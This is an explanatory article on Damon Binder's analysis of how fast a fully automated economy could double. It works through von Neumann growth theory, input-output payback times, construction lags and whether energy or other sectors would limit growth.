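# Can a fully automated economy double as fast as its energy supply, and which sector would hold it back?

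## What does it mean for an automated economy to double?

In a fully automated economy, AI systems and robots do all the work, so only physical capital limits production. Physical capital is the lasting equipment and structures that production needs, such as machines, buildings, power lines and, in this case, robots. No fully automated economy exists, but economists and AI researchers study the idea because an economy that could build its own workers might grow far faster than any on record. How much faster depends on how long factories, power plants, mines, robots and chip plants take to produce more of themselves, which can be partly calculated.

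Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online posts, attempts that calculation. Binder found that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017, with no new technology except the automation itself, could double about once a year, whereas today's economies take decades.

### Why workers limit growth today

A bakery with one oven and one baker gains little from a second oven, because nobody is free to run it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that whole economies are in much the same position. There is little point in building extra factories, because they would stand idle for lack of workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. This stays true however cheap machines become, because nobody can manufacture workers.

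Robots would change that because factories can make them. On Binder's figures, if a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock, it earns back its price in about six weeks. More factories could then make up for a shortage of workers by building robots, but they would need steel, electricity, motors and chips to do so. Growth would then be limited by how fast the whole stock of capital can copy itself.

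None of this requires continual invention. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research too would speed up growth further, but automating research alone might not have such a dramatic effect.

In the fastest-growing version of this economy, the output is mostly machinery, materials, energy and buildings, bought by whoever is building the next factory. A reader who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, but this growth doesn't require anyone to. It does assume that owners want to keep building. If they reinvested only half of the output and people consumed the rest, Binder estimates that the economy would double in 20 months.

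### A factory that makes factories

A hypothetical factory makes only factory parts, 1,000 tonnes of them a year. Building another one takes 800 tonnes of parts for the factory itself and wears out cranes and lorries that contain another 200 tonnes. The factory therefore needs a year to make the parts for one copy of itself. That year is its own payback time, which is the time a sector's capital takes to produce the amount of the sector's own product that goes, directly and indirectly, into replacing that capital. For a steel mill, it is the time the mill takes to produce as much steel as the mill contains, plus its share of the steel in the machines that built it.

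If every tonne of parts goes into new capacity, the factories themselves don't wear out, and each new piece of capacity starts work at once, the stock of factories grows at a rate of 1 per year. At its initial pace, the stock would take a year to double. But the new factories also make parts, so growth compounds and the stock doubles in a little over eight months.

The growth rate here is a continuous rate per year, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate.

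| Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Size after one year, if the rate lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 1.02 times |
| 0.26 | 2.6 years | 1.3 times |
| 0.69 | 1 year | 2 times |
| 1.39 | 6 months | 4 times |
| 16 | 16 days | about 9 million times |

The bottom row would be absurd as a forecast for a whole year, because an economy can keep growing at that rate only while it has room to expand. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the land on Earth would produce roughly 6,000 terawatts. That leaves room for a little over eight doublings, which would take about four and a half months at 16 days each.

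Real factories also have a lag between committing an input and the first useful output it makes possible. If a builder pours concrete for a house in March and a family moves in in September, the concrete's lag is six months. For large plants, Binder takes about six months of construction as current best practice, citing Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which was built in 168 days. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so the average lag per tonne is about half the construction time.

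Suppose each tonne added to the parts factory sits idle for six months before it starts producing. The growth rate drops from 1 to about 0.70 per year, and the doubling time rises from eight months to about a year, because the parts now entering service were made when there were fewer factories. A six-month delay barely affects an economy that doubles every thirty years, but it greatly slows one that would otherwise double in weeks.

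The parts factory is also unrealistic because it needs nothing from anyone else. A real sector has a production recipe, which is the list of inputs and capital it needs to make one unit of output. The recipe for a loaf of bread is flour, yeast, electricity and some minutes of oven time. The flour is an input because it is used up in making the loaf, while the oven is capital because it can be used again. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other, give these recipes for a whole country, and companion accounts record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Binder used the American tables for 2017, which distinguish about 400 industries.

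Almost every recipe uses energy, so energy has its own payback measure. The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to deliver as much energy as was used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. A stock of these panels would take at least about a week to double (0.69 times ten days), even with unlimited labour, glass and land.

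Suppose the parts factory needs electric motors, and the motor industry takes two years to double. A stockpile of motors, or a design that uses fewer, would help for a while, but after that the factory could expand no faster than its supply of motors. The economy's maximum growth rate is the fastest rate at which all sectors can grow together when all output is reinvested. The inputs each sector needs to make its output determine this rate.

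### Physical output, energy use and GDP

An economy doubling can mean at least three things. It can mean that physical output doubles in every sector, so that the economy makes twice as many trucks, machine tools and tonnes of steel a year. It can mean that energy use doubles, so that power plants deliver twice as many kilowatt-hours. Or it can mean that gross domestic product (GDP), the total market value of final goods and services, doubles.

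The three grow at the same rate as long as the mix of goods, their relative prices and the energy needed to make each good stay fixed. Once the mix changes, they grow at different rates. For example, suppose a toy economy produces 100 trucks and 100 haircuts a year, each selling for one dollar, and uses nine-tenths of its energy on the trucks. Robots then double truck production while people still cut the hair, and the price of a truck falls to 50 cents.

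Energy use has risen by 90 per cent. Physical output has doubled in one sector and stayed the same in the other. Total spending is still $200. Statisticians would correct for the price change, but there is no single right way to do it. Output rose by 50 per cent at the old prices and by 33 per cent at the new ones. American national accounts take the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which here gives a rise of about 41 per cent.

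Automation would change the mix far more than this. Construction makes up 4.7 per cent of American output today and would make up 19.5 per cent in the fastest-growing mix Binder calculates. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. He warns against taking those shares literally, because they are in current dollars and relative prices would change a lot.

Sectors would also double at different times as the economy moved from one mix to the other. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Halfway through the transition, there would be no single answer to whether the economy had doubled.

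For these reasons Binder counts physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP. Physical output is also what matters for identifying which sector holds the others back, and unless otherwise noted, a doubling of the whole economy means a doubling of its physical output. However, nobody can keep accounts in tonnes and kilowatt-hours for millions of products, so the tables group products into industries and record dollars, and the calculation treats a dollar's worth of an industry's output as a fixed physical bundle. This works tolerably for steel but less well for an industry whose products differ widely or change quickly.

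Much of the economic literature still measures growth by GDP, so its figures need to be compared carefully with growth in physical output. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when real gross world product in a year exceeds 130 per cent of its highest earlier level. If sustained, growth at that threshold has a continuous rate of 0.26 per year and a doubling time of 2.6 years. They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth before 2100, but caution that this prediction applies economic models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. An economy whose physical output doubled every year might not meet their definition, depending on what happened to prices.

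### The open question and the work behind it

In June 2026, Binder dropped the assumption of 2017 methods for the energy sector alone and asked how fast it could expand with better technology. He estimated that a solar power system designed for rapid copying could double in about two weeks. He left open whether the rest of the economy could keep pace. He thought mining and smelting were unlikely to slow growth much. He was more concerned about vehicles, robots and silicon chips, which need much longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He thought it plausible that these would limit growth more than energy would, but found them harder to reason about from first principles.

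Two weeks is therefore the fastest the economy could double if no other sector were slower than energy. With the methods of 2017, the whole economy needs roughly a year, more than twenty times as long. A fully automated economy with better technology in every sector would fall somewhere between the two, but where is an open question that depends on machinery and chips.

These posts appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and have not been peer reviewed. Binder has a doctorate in physics from Princeton and works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. The series grew out of a project that Holden Karnofsky started, with substantial earlier work by Constantin Arnscheidt and Adin Richards. Its main result, annual doubling, is in line with earlier estimates by Robin Hanson and by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, among others.

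Binder says that he wrote the appendices to the opening part with heavy help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that they are less polished than the main text. Anyone with the patience can redo the calculation of annual doubling, because it starts from public tables. The energy estimate relies more on Claude, which helped to design the power system, sized the plants that would build it, and estimated how long each plant would take to construct. Those numbers describe equipment that nobody has built, and an outside engineer would have to check them one at a time.

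The whole series also assumes full automation. Binder judged in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to doing all the cognitive work that people do, and reported that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post that shares a podcast interview with Binder, accepts that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they provide very little information about how likely it is. That seems right about the input-output calculations, which assume full automation and work out how fast the economy would grow. Binder's argument about likelihood is that states and firms that held back would fall behind those that did not, but this is an argument about politics that relies little on the input-output tables.

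On 9 May 2026, Binder revised the first part of the series, recalibrating the costs of robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. In a fifth part, published after the energy estimate, Binder concludes that robots are probably not the bottleneck, because people with sufficiently capable AI would probably know which robots to build to replace human workers at each task. Binder does not work out there whether robot factories and their suppliers could copy themselves fast enough to match a two-week doubling of energy, so that question remains open. As of early October 2026, there was no sign of a sixth part or of a correction to the energy estimate.

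## How do the sectors together determine the fastest possible growth?

A robot factory needs steel, a steel mill needs electricity, and a power plant needs both steel and robots. How fast each can expand depends on how fast the others can, so an analyst has to solve for all the sectors at once. John von Neumann first presented the mathematics for this at a Princeton seminar in 1932.

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), von Neumann described an economy in which producers make goods mainly from other goods. He assumed that labour could expand without limit and that people consumed only the necessities of life, so that all the surplus went back into production. These assumptions don't suit an economy of people, but they come close to describing a fully automated one, where adding labour means building more robots and the robots need electricity and spare parts.

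Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a single rate of expansion, which depends only on the available production processes and equals the interest rate. An economy growing at 0.8 per year would therefore also have an interest rate of 0.8 per year, making delays very expensive.

His paper contained no data. The economist Wassily Leontief supplied the statistical side by developing input-output tables in the 1930s. In an article on the method, he complained that most economists still relied on "professional intuition" to connect facts with theory. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. He added growth to the method later. Dietzenbacher and Lahr note in *Leontief and dynamic regional models* (2009) that his 1941 book on the American economy did not mention dynamics,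 and that he presented a fairly complete dynamic theory only in 1949.

### From recipes to a growth rate

The encyclopaedia article *Input–Output Analysis* gives an example in which farmers use up 25 bushels of wheat and 14 yards of cloth to produce 100 bushels of wheat. That is 0.25 bushels of wheat and 0.14 yards of cloth for each bushel produced. The matrix A holds these numbers for every sector, with a column for each sector's inputs per unit of output and a row for each product. If x lists what every sector produces in a year, then Ax lists how much of each product the sectors use up in producing it.

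The matrix B has the same layout but records capital. Each entry is the stock of one product that a sector must hold per unit of its annual output. A mill that holds $2 million of machinery and makes $1 million of steel a year has an entry of 2 in the machinery row. Bx is all the capital in the economy, so an economy growing at rate g has to add gBx each year.

The matrix D records how much capital the economy has to replace each year, again per unit of output. If the mill's machinery loses a tenth of its value annually, the entry is 0.2. (Von Neumann treated wear more exactly, by counting a new machine and an old one as different goods, but that takes far more data.)

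If nobody consumes anything, all output goes into one of these three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Moving the first two uses to the left gives

(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. The left side is the output that remains after the economy has covered its inputs and its worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital that it needs in order to grow at the rate g.

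In an economy with a single product, simple division gives the fastest possible growth rate. Suppose the product is steel. Each tonne of annual output uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel, wears out another 0.1 tonnes, and requires a mill containing 0.5 tonnes. That leaves 0.7 tonnes for new mills. The growth rate is 0.7 divided by 0.5, or 1.4 per year, so the economy doubles in about six months. A mill takes 0.5 divided by 0.7, or about 0.71 years, to produce enough surplus steel to build another mill of the same size.

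With many products, a matrix takes the place of the payback time:

T = (I − A − D)⁻¹B

Each column of T lists the total output needed from every sector to add one unit of annual capacity in a given sector. The steel column, for example, includes the machinery in a new mill, the electricity used to make that machinery, the copper that wore out in delivering that electricity, and so on up the supply chain. The entry where the steel row crosses the steel column is the steel sector's own payback time.

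The balance is now x = gTx, so each sector's output must equal g times what the expansion of all the sectors requires from it. If the economy makes too many trucks and too few machine tools, no single g works for both. Only one mix of outputs satisfies the equation for every sector. This mix is an eigenvector of T, a list that T multiplies by a constant without changing its proportions. The constant is called an eigenvalue. Since Tx = x/g, the growth rate g is 1 divided by the eigenvalue.

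A matrix with hundreds of rows has hundreds of eigenvalues. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, only the largest comes with a mix in which all outputs are positive, as long as no entry of T is negative and every sector depends on every other, at least indirectly. The other eigenvalues would require some sector to produce a negative amount. The largest eigenvalue is a length of time and can be thought of as the payback time of the whole economy.

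The fastest possible growth rate, g, can be negative, since von Neumann allowed for an economy that shrinks because its processes use up more than they make. An economy also doesn't start growing at g on the day it automates, because it starts with the wrong mix. *The AI Industrial Explosion* relies here on the turnpike theorem, which holds that the best way to carry out any sufficiently long plan for growth is to move to the fastest-growing mix and stay near it for most of the plan.

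### What a sector's own payback time leaves out

In the balanced economy, a sector's output has to cover the expansion of every sector, including its own. If a sector's own payback time is half a year, expanding it takes a fraction g/2 of its output, where g is measured per year. That fraction can't exceed 1, so g can't exceed 2 per year. In general, g is at most 1 divided by any sector's own payback time.

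This holds whatever the rest of the economy looks like, so an engineer who can estimate only one sector can still put an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow. Binder's two-week figure for solar power is a limit of this kind, extended to the factories that build the power system.

But the limit can be far too generous. Suppose an economy makes only machine tools and motors. In either sector, adding one unit of annual output takes 0.05 units of the sector's own product and 1 unit of the other's. Both own payback times are 0.05 years, and each on its own would allow growth of 20 per year, a doubling in under two weeks. Yet of every 105 motors the economy makes, 100 have to go into new machine-tool plants and only five into new motor plants. The matrix T is

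| | To expand machine tools | To expand motors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools needed | 0.05 | 1 |
| Motors needed | 1 | 0.05 |

and its largest eigenvalue is 1.05. The growth rate is 1 divided by 1.05, or 0.95 per year, and the economy doubles in about nine months.

A sector's own payback time leaves this out because it is calculated as if suppliers already had enough capacity. For a new motor plant, it counts the motors installed in the plant and those worn out while building it, but not the motors in the additional machine-tool plants that a growing motor industry will need.

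The loop slows growth much only if each sector needs a lot of the other's output. If a machine-tool plant still needed a full unit of motors, but a motor plant needed only 0.01 units of machine tools, the growth rate would be about 6.7 per year.

A sector with a short own payback time can therefore still hold back growth. In Binder's American data, the longest own payback time of any sector would by itself allow growth roughly eight times as fast as the whole economy achieves. Even if robots or machine tools had a short payback time, we would still need to know how much they and the rest of the economy use of each other's output.

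Because no entry of T is negative, an analyst who fills in some entries and leaves the rest at zero still gets an upper limit on growth. Filling in more entries can lower that limit but can't raise it. For example, adding vehicles, robots and chips to Binder's energy system can lengthen the two-week doubling time, but can't shorten it unless someone also finds a better design.

### Three tests for the binding sector

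People who ask which sector is the bottleneck may have any of three tests in mind. The payback test picks out the sector with the longest own payback time. The small-improvement test identifies the sector that would raise the growth rate most if it took slightly fewer resources to expand. The free-supply test measures how fast the economy could grow if one sector's product were free.

These can disagree completely, as another invented economy shows. It makes machine tools, motors and electricity, and expanding each sector takes the following amounts.

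| | To expand machine tools | To expand motors | To expand electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools needed | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Motors needed | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Electricity needed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The economy grows at 0.70 per year. Applying the three tests to each sector gives:

| Sector | Own payback time | Growth rate if the sector took 10 per cent less of everything to expand | Growth rate if its product were free |
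|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | 0.50 years | 0.734 | 1.12 |
| Motors | 0.05 years | 0.730 | 1.67 |
| Electricity | 0.60 years | 0.710 | 0.77 |

Electricity has the longest payback time of its own, but growth would speed up least if electricity were the sector slightly improved or the one whose product no longer had to be made. A small improvement helps most in machine tools, which have a fairly long payback time of their own and also exchange a lot with motors. Removing the need to make a product helps most for motors, even though they have by far the shortest payback time of their own, because both other sectors depend on them. Machine tools and electricity would then no longer be linked, and only their own payback times would limit their growth.

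The small-improvement test is the most useful one for deciding where to put engineering effort, and the binding sector is the one that ranks highest on it. If every sector needed 1 per cent less to expand, growth would rise by about 1 per cent, and the test gives each sector's share of that rise. Here the shares are about 46 per cent for machine tools, 40 per cent for motors and 14 per cent for electricity. In an economy with 400 sectors, the binding one might account for only a few per cent, and calling it a bottleneck would then be misleading.

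The free-supply test is better for judging how much a huge stockpile or a perfect substitute could raise growth. It also helps avoid overestimating the gain, since growth would rise only to the limit set by the remaining sectors.

A sector can't limit growth on any of these tests if the rest of the automated economy doesn't need its output. A cattle herd can't double in weeks, however many robots tend it, but no machine tool, power plant or robot needs beef, so the other sectors could grow faster than the herd. The same goes for services to people. Binder remarks that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast the automated economy can grow. The analyst has to leave such sectors out of T, because the largest eigenvalue might otherwise come from a sector like cattle that doesn't limit the others.

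Von Neumann avoided this problem by assuming that every process involves every good, if only in a tiny amount, because the economy might otherwise break up into disconnected parts. But with fixed recipes, a tiny requirement for a good whose supply grows very slowly is enough to hold back the whole economy. For example, if every robot needed one gram of leather and nothing else would do, robots could multiply no faster than cattle once the stocks of leather had run out. In practice, engineers would redesign the robot, so how much such a requirement limits growth depends on how easily recipes can change.

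### When output arrives late

A six-month lag cut the growth rate of the hypothetical parts factory from 1 to 0.70 per year, and the same reasoning gives a formula for any lag. Suppose that a group of factories would grow at a rate k without a lag, meaning that each factory produces k times its own capital in a year. If the group has been growing at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−g × lag) when it made the capital that enters service today. So

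g = k·e^(−g × lag)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the earlier group smaller by comparison.

| Growth rate without a lag (k) | With a one-month lag | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 10 per year | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 per year | 19.6 | 5.7 |

When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, as in the top row with a one-month lag, the growth rate stays close to k, so better factories raise growth almost proportionally. They add little when the lag is long. With a six-month lag, raising k from 10 to 100 only about doubles the growth rate. Taking logarithms of the formula shows why, since g equals ln(k/g) divided by the lag. Halving a long lag therefore raises growth far more than doubling what each factory can make.

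An economy can still double several times within a single lag. In the bottom row, the doubling time with a six-month lag is about six weeks. At that rate, most capital is under construction at any moment, and the few working factories are productive enough to keep supplying more.

This constraint is severe at the speeds considered here. To double every 16 days with a six-month lag, the economy would need a k of about 48,000, so each factory would have to produce as much capital as it contains every 11 minutes. With a one-month lag, it would have to do so only every six days. No plausible improvement in machinery could make up for six-month lags throughout an economy that doubles about every two weeks.

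Lags enter the matrix calculation in the same way. *The AI Industrial Explosion* multiplies each kind of capital in B by e^(g × lag), the factor by which the economy grows during the lag. T now depends on g, which is itself calculated from T, so Binder guesses a value of g, works out T, calculates a new g and repeats until the answer settles. Today's capital costs already include a small allowance for lags, because investors charge interest while a factory is being built. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a two-year lag adds about 10 per cent to the cost of capital, but in an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same materials could have multiplied almost fivefold in that time.

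The lag in the formula should include only the time from committing the materials to using the product. While an order waits in a queue, nobody has committed any copper or steel to it, so no capital sits idle. A buyer may wait several years for a large power transformer, but Binder puts the time to make one at about three months, and the rest is time in the queue. He puts the build time at about a year for a ship's hull and nine to twelve months for an airliner's frame, though both industries have order books that stretch over several years.

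A backlog shows that customers want more transformers than the existing plants can make. Building more plants would fix this, and the calculation already counts those plants through B. If they need something that takes very long to make, that will appear as a long lag or a large capital requirement of their own. In a steadily growing economy, buyers could also order well ahead. A backlog slows growth when it is unexpected, because a finished factory waiting for its transformer leaves all its other equipment idle. Such surprises seem likely in the first years of a build-out, when demand for machinery would jump.

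### Growth rates for the American economy

Binder could match products to producers in 398 of the 402 industries in the American tables for 2017. For the capital matrix, he took the government's estimates of the equipment and structures each industry holds, which are sorted into roughly 60 types, and assigned each type to the sector that makes it. He also added public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private firms could not operate without them. This raised the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

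The capital data are much coarser than the recipes, covering only about 70 industries. Each of the 398 sectors takes the capital intensity of the larger industry it belongs to, so makers of machine tools and makers of lawnmowers are assigned the same amount of capital per dollar of output. Such errors may largely cancel out across the whole economy, but they may not for a single specialised sector, and specialised sectors might be the ones that limit growth.

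The answer depends a good deal on how many hours the machines run. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares four cases, mostly using a Census Bureau survey of factories:

- In current operation, plants produce what they actually produced.
- In full production, they keep their existing shifts but leave no machine idle during them.
- In emergency operation, they run around the clock as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes.
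- In the theoretical maximum, they run all 168 hours of the week without a stop.

Longer operating hours reduce the capital needed per unit of output but not the materials, since a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore no matter how many hours a day the mill runs.

Binder then adds the cost of replacing workers with robots and computers. Each sector needs robots in proportion to its physical labour, and computing in proportion to all its labour. The central case uses the $30,000 robot and a data centre that costs $425,000 per eight-chip server, including the building, power supply and cooling. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a figure from Carlsmith, so one server replaces about 130 workers.

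| Operating hours | Growth rate with free labour | Growth rate with central robot and computing costs | Growth rate with costs ten times higher | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

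The central result is a growth rate of 0.79 per year at emergency operation, which doubles the economy in about ten and a half months. Binder expects a fully automated economy to run between emergency operation and the theoretical maximum. Robots could service machines faster than human crews do, but cutting tools would still wear out and furnaces would still have to cool.

Replacing workers reduces growth by less than a tenth in the central case. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, Binder's table shows growth at emergency operation falling from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and the doubling time lengthening to a year and a half, although he later wrote that such an increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. The plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000, so the tenfold case covers only part of it. The conclusion that growth would be far faster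 than today's still holds, but it relies on fairly efficient AI.

Running machines harder may also wear them out sooner. Binder assumes that they lose value at the same yearly rate however many hours they run. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would fall only slightly, by about 0.025 per year at emergency operation and about 0.09 at the theoretical maximum. Costlier mining and energy, together with lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, lower the rates further, from 0.79 to 0.59 at emergency operation and from 1.26 to 0.95 at the theoretical maximum.

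To see whether the United States was unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 industrial countries at current operating hours, using tables with only 45 sectors. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits that have little to do with local factories, and Britain, whose capital data looked wrong. Growth rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The United States is also at 0.54, lower than the 0.61 from the detailed tables, and Binder attributes the difference to merging unlike industries into one sector.

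The agreement is good evidence that annual doubling isn't a quirk of American statistics. It is weaker evidence of how a very differently organised economy would perform, because these countries are all fairly rich and make things in similar ways. China is missing because Binder could not find reliable data. He expects its rate to be somewhat higher, since Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

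All these rates assume that the economy reinvests everything left after covering inputs and wear. If it reinvests only a share of that, growth falls roughly in proportion, so reinvesting half gives a doubling time of about 20 months. To estimate what share people would choose, Binder uses the Ramsey rule, a standard rule in economics. Growth equals the maximum rate minus people's impatience, all divided by a number that measures how strongly they prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. Perfectly patient people would reinvest everything if that number were 1 and half if it were 2. In a survey that Binder cites, economists' most common answer was 1 and their average was 1.35.

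Binder's growth rates fall to 0.32 per year at emergency operation and 0.57 at the theoretical maximum when savers are somewhat less patient and mining costs and lags are included. The economy would then double in about 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively. People who expected a war or another catastrophe might save even less, since they could not count on enjoying the returns.

The Ramsey rule applies to a single planner with no rivals. If two countries of equal size could each grow at up to 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Binder thinks such competition would push saving well above what people would otherwise prefer.

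## Is energy the slowest sector with today's technology?

Binder concludes that with today's technology, energy production limits growth more than any other sector. That is clearly true of an economy that runs on solar panels, but in one that burns fossil fuels, energy is only one of several limits.

To compare sectors, Binder calculated own payback times for a stripped-down version of the 2017 American economy, in which factories run around the clock and robots and computers replace the workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also removes what firms buy only because people work there, such as offices, payroll services and the lunches a mining company provides. It cuts the cost of vehicles by a tenth because they no longer need driver's cabs. Removing these expenses raises the rate at which the economy could grow from 0.79 to 1.15 per year. Lags would reduce that to 0.88 even if builders matched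 the fastest times on record, but the payback times below exclude lags.

One version of the calculation keeps today's mix of energy sources. In the other, electricity replaces fossil fuels and comes from large solar farms.

| Sector | Own payback time, today's energy mix (days) | Own payback time, solar (days) | Growth limit, today's energy mix (per year) | Growth limit, solar (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
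| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 | 9.0 | 88.6 |
| Electricity generation | 30 | 572 | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Machine shops | 19 | 19 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Cranes, conveyors and similar equipment | 17 | 17 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | | | 1.15 | 0.48 |

### An economy on solar power

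In the solar version, electricity's own payback time is about 19 months. The next longest, for machine tools, is 29 days. The whole economy doubles in about 17 months. At that rate, three-quarters of all electricity goes into expanding the electricity supply, either directly or through the factories that make panels, steel and glass for it.

Electricity's payback time is 19 times as long here as with today's energy mix, for two reasons. A solar farm burns no fuel, so nearly all of its cost is equipment built in advance. Furnaces and trucks that used to burn coal, gas or diesel also now run on electricity, so each panel takes much more electricity to make. For oil and gas, the payback time falls from 41 days to four, because building a well takes hardly any oil or gas once steelworks and trucks are electric.

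Nuclear power would not speed growth much compared with solar. In an earlier calculation that still included offices, *The AI Industrial Explosion* put growth at 0.45 per year with solar panels and four hours of batteries, and at 0.50 with nuclear plants, both at the costs expected for 2030. Fossil fuels gave 0.79. The solar and nuclear figures are probably too high. A reader objected that four hours of batteries are not enough for a solar grid, and Binder agreed. The nuclear figure leaves out the years it takes to build the plants.

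### An economy on fossil fuels

With today's energy mix, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, 41 days, followed by electricity at 30 and machine tools at 29. The capital data are too coarse for the one-day gap between electricity and machine tools to mean much.

These payback times are also far too short to explain why the economy doesn't grow faster. Only about an eighth of oil and gas output goes into expanding oil and gas, and about a tenth of machine-tool output into expanding machine tools. Growth is limited mostly by the output that sectors need from one another.

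The table understates energy's payback time in one respect. A gas-fired power station needs gas wells, but the table counts gas wells, coal mines and refineries in a different sector. If a single company owned the wells, refineries and power stations, its payback time would be longer than 41 days.

Another way to judge energy is by how growth responds when energy takes more equipment to produce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tried this for oil and gas, to allow for deposits that are harder to reach. These figures again come from the economy with offices.

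| Equipment that oil and gas needs per unit of output | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's amount | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 2 times | 0.73 | 11 months |
| 5 times | 0.58 | 14 months |
| 10 times | 0.41 | 20 months |
| 20 times | 0.23 | 3 years |

Doubling the equipment that oil and gas needs lowers growth by about 7 per cent, which corresponds to a share of roughly 8 per cent on the small-improvement test. That is a lot for one sector out of nearly 400, but it means that if oil and gas needed a tenth less equipment, growth would rise by less than 1 per cent.

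The lower rows matter because cheap oil would soon run out. People have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Firms have made oil from coal and natural gas commercially, but on a much smaller scale than this would take. Binder expects coal and gas to last far longer than oil, but thinks climate damage would limit their use before they ran out. An economy that kept doubling would therefore probably have to give up fossil fuels at some point. If it then relied only on solar farms like today's, energy would be by far its slowest sector.

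### What free energy would achieve

Binder also set every sector's energy inputs to zero to estimate how fast the economy could grow if energy were free. Growth rose from 1.15 per year with today's energy mix to about 1.5, and the doubling time fell from about seven months to five and a half.

This experiment is more informative than the payback times because it covers all kinds of energy at once and includes the wells and power stations that other sectors depend on. The payback time of the whole economy (1 divided by the growth rate) falls from about ten months to eight, so energy accounts for a little under a quarter of the payback time.

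Binder reports the experiment only for today's energy mix. But the other sectors have nearly the same recipes in the solar version, so making energy free should raise growth there to about 1.5 per year as well, up from 0.48. This threefold increase would mean that energy accounts for about two-thirds of the economy's payback time.

Even with a perfect energy system, the economy would therefore need at least five and a half months to double if every other sector kept its 2017 methods. Binder estimates that a redesigned solar power system could double in two weeks. To keep up with it, the other sectors would have to expand roughly ten times as fast as their 2017 methods allow.

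Binder expects machine tools, steel and other capital goods to become the limit once energy is free. None of these is slow by itself, but they need a lot of each other's output. To find out which matters most, someone would have to repeat the experiment with free machinery, then free steel, and so on.

### How the payback times compare with engineering studies

Engineers usually estimate energy payback times by adding up the energy that went into each material and component. Binder judged that his results broadly match published estimates of this kind, at around a year for present-day energy sources. The match is fairly good for solar power, with an engineering estimate of about a year for today's large silicon solar farms and 19 months from the input-output tables.

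For fossil fuels, the comparison is less useful, because the 30 days in the table includes only the electricity used to build power stations. Much of the energy used to make their steel and cement comes from burning coal and gas, which an energy payback time would also include. The same power station could therefore have an own payback time of a month and an energy payback time of a year. Neither figure includes the gas that the station burns to generate electricity. If that gas were counted, the station would never pay back its energy, because it burns more energy than it delivers.

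Published payback times also depend on how the engineer counts electricity. Suppose that making a solar panel takes 1,000 megajoules of fuel, and that the panel delivers 800 megajoules of electricity a year. If the engineer counts the electricity as delivered, the panel pays back its energy in 15 months. Most studies instead count primary energy, the fuel that a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. If the station turns 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity, the panel replaces 2,000 megajoules of fuel a year and pays back in six months.

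Binder considers delivered energy more relevant here because a solar economy has no fuel-burning power stations to replace and has to make its next panels with the electricity it gets. But this measure can be too pessimistic. If power stations burned all 1,000 megajoules of fuel to supply the panel factory, the factory received only 400 megajoules of electricity, which a solar economy could deliver in six months. If the factory burned the fuel for heat, electric heaters would need about as much energy as the fuel contained, which would take 15 months to deliver. Panel factories use both heat and electricity, so the right figure is somewhere in between.

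This uncertainty is too small to change which sector is slowest in the solar economy. Even if the true payback time of solar electricity were half of 19 months, it would still be about ten times that of machine tools.

### Starting from today's economy

The United States makes far too little machinery and metal to grow at these rates immediately, so it would first have to expand those industries. Binder modelled this transition with a simplified table of 71 sectors. In the model, a planner continually decides how hard to run existing plants and what to build next, while people keep consuming as much as they do today.

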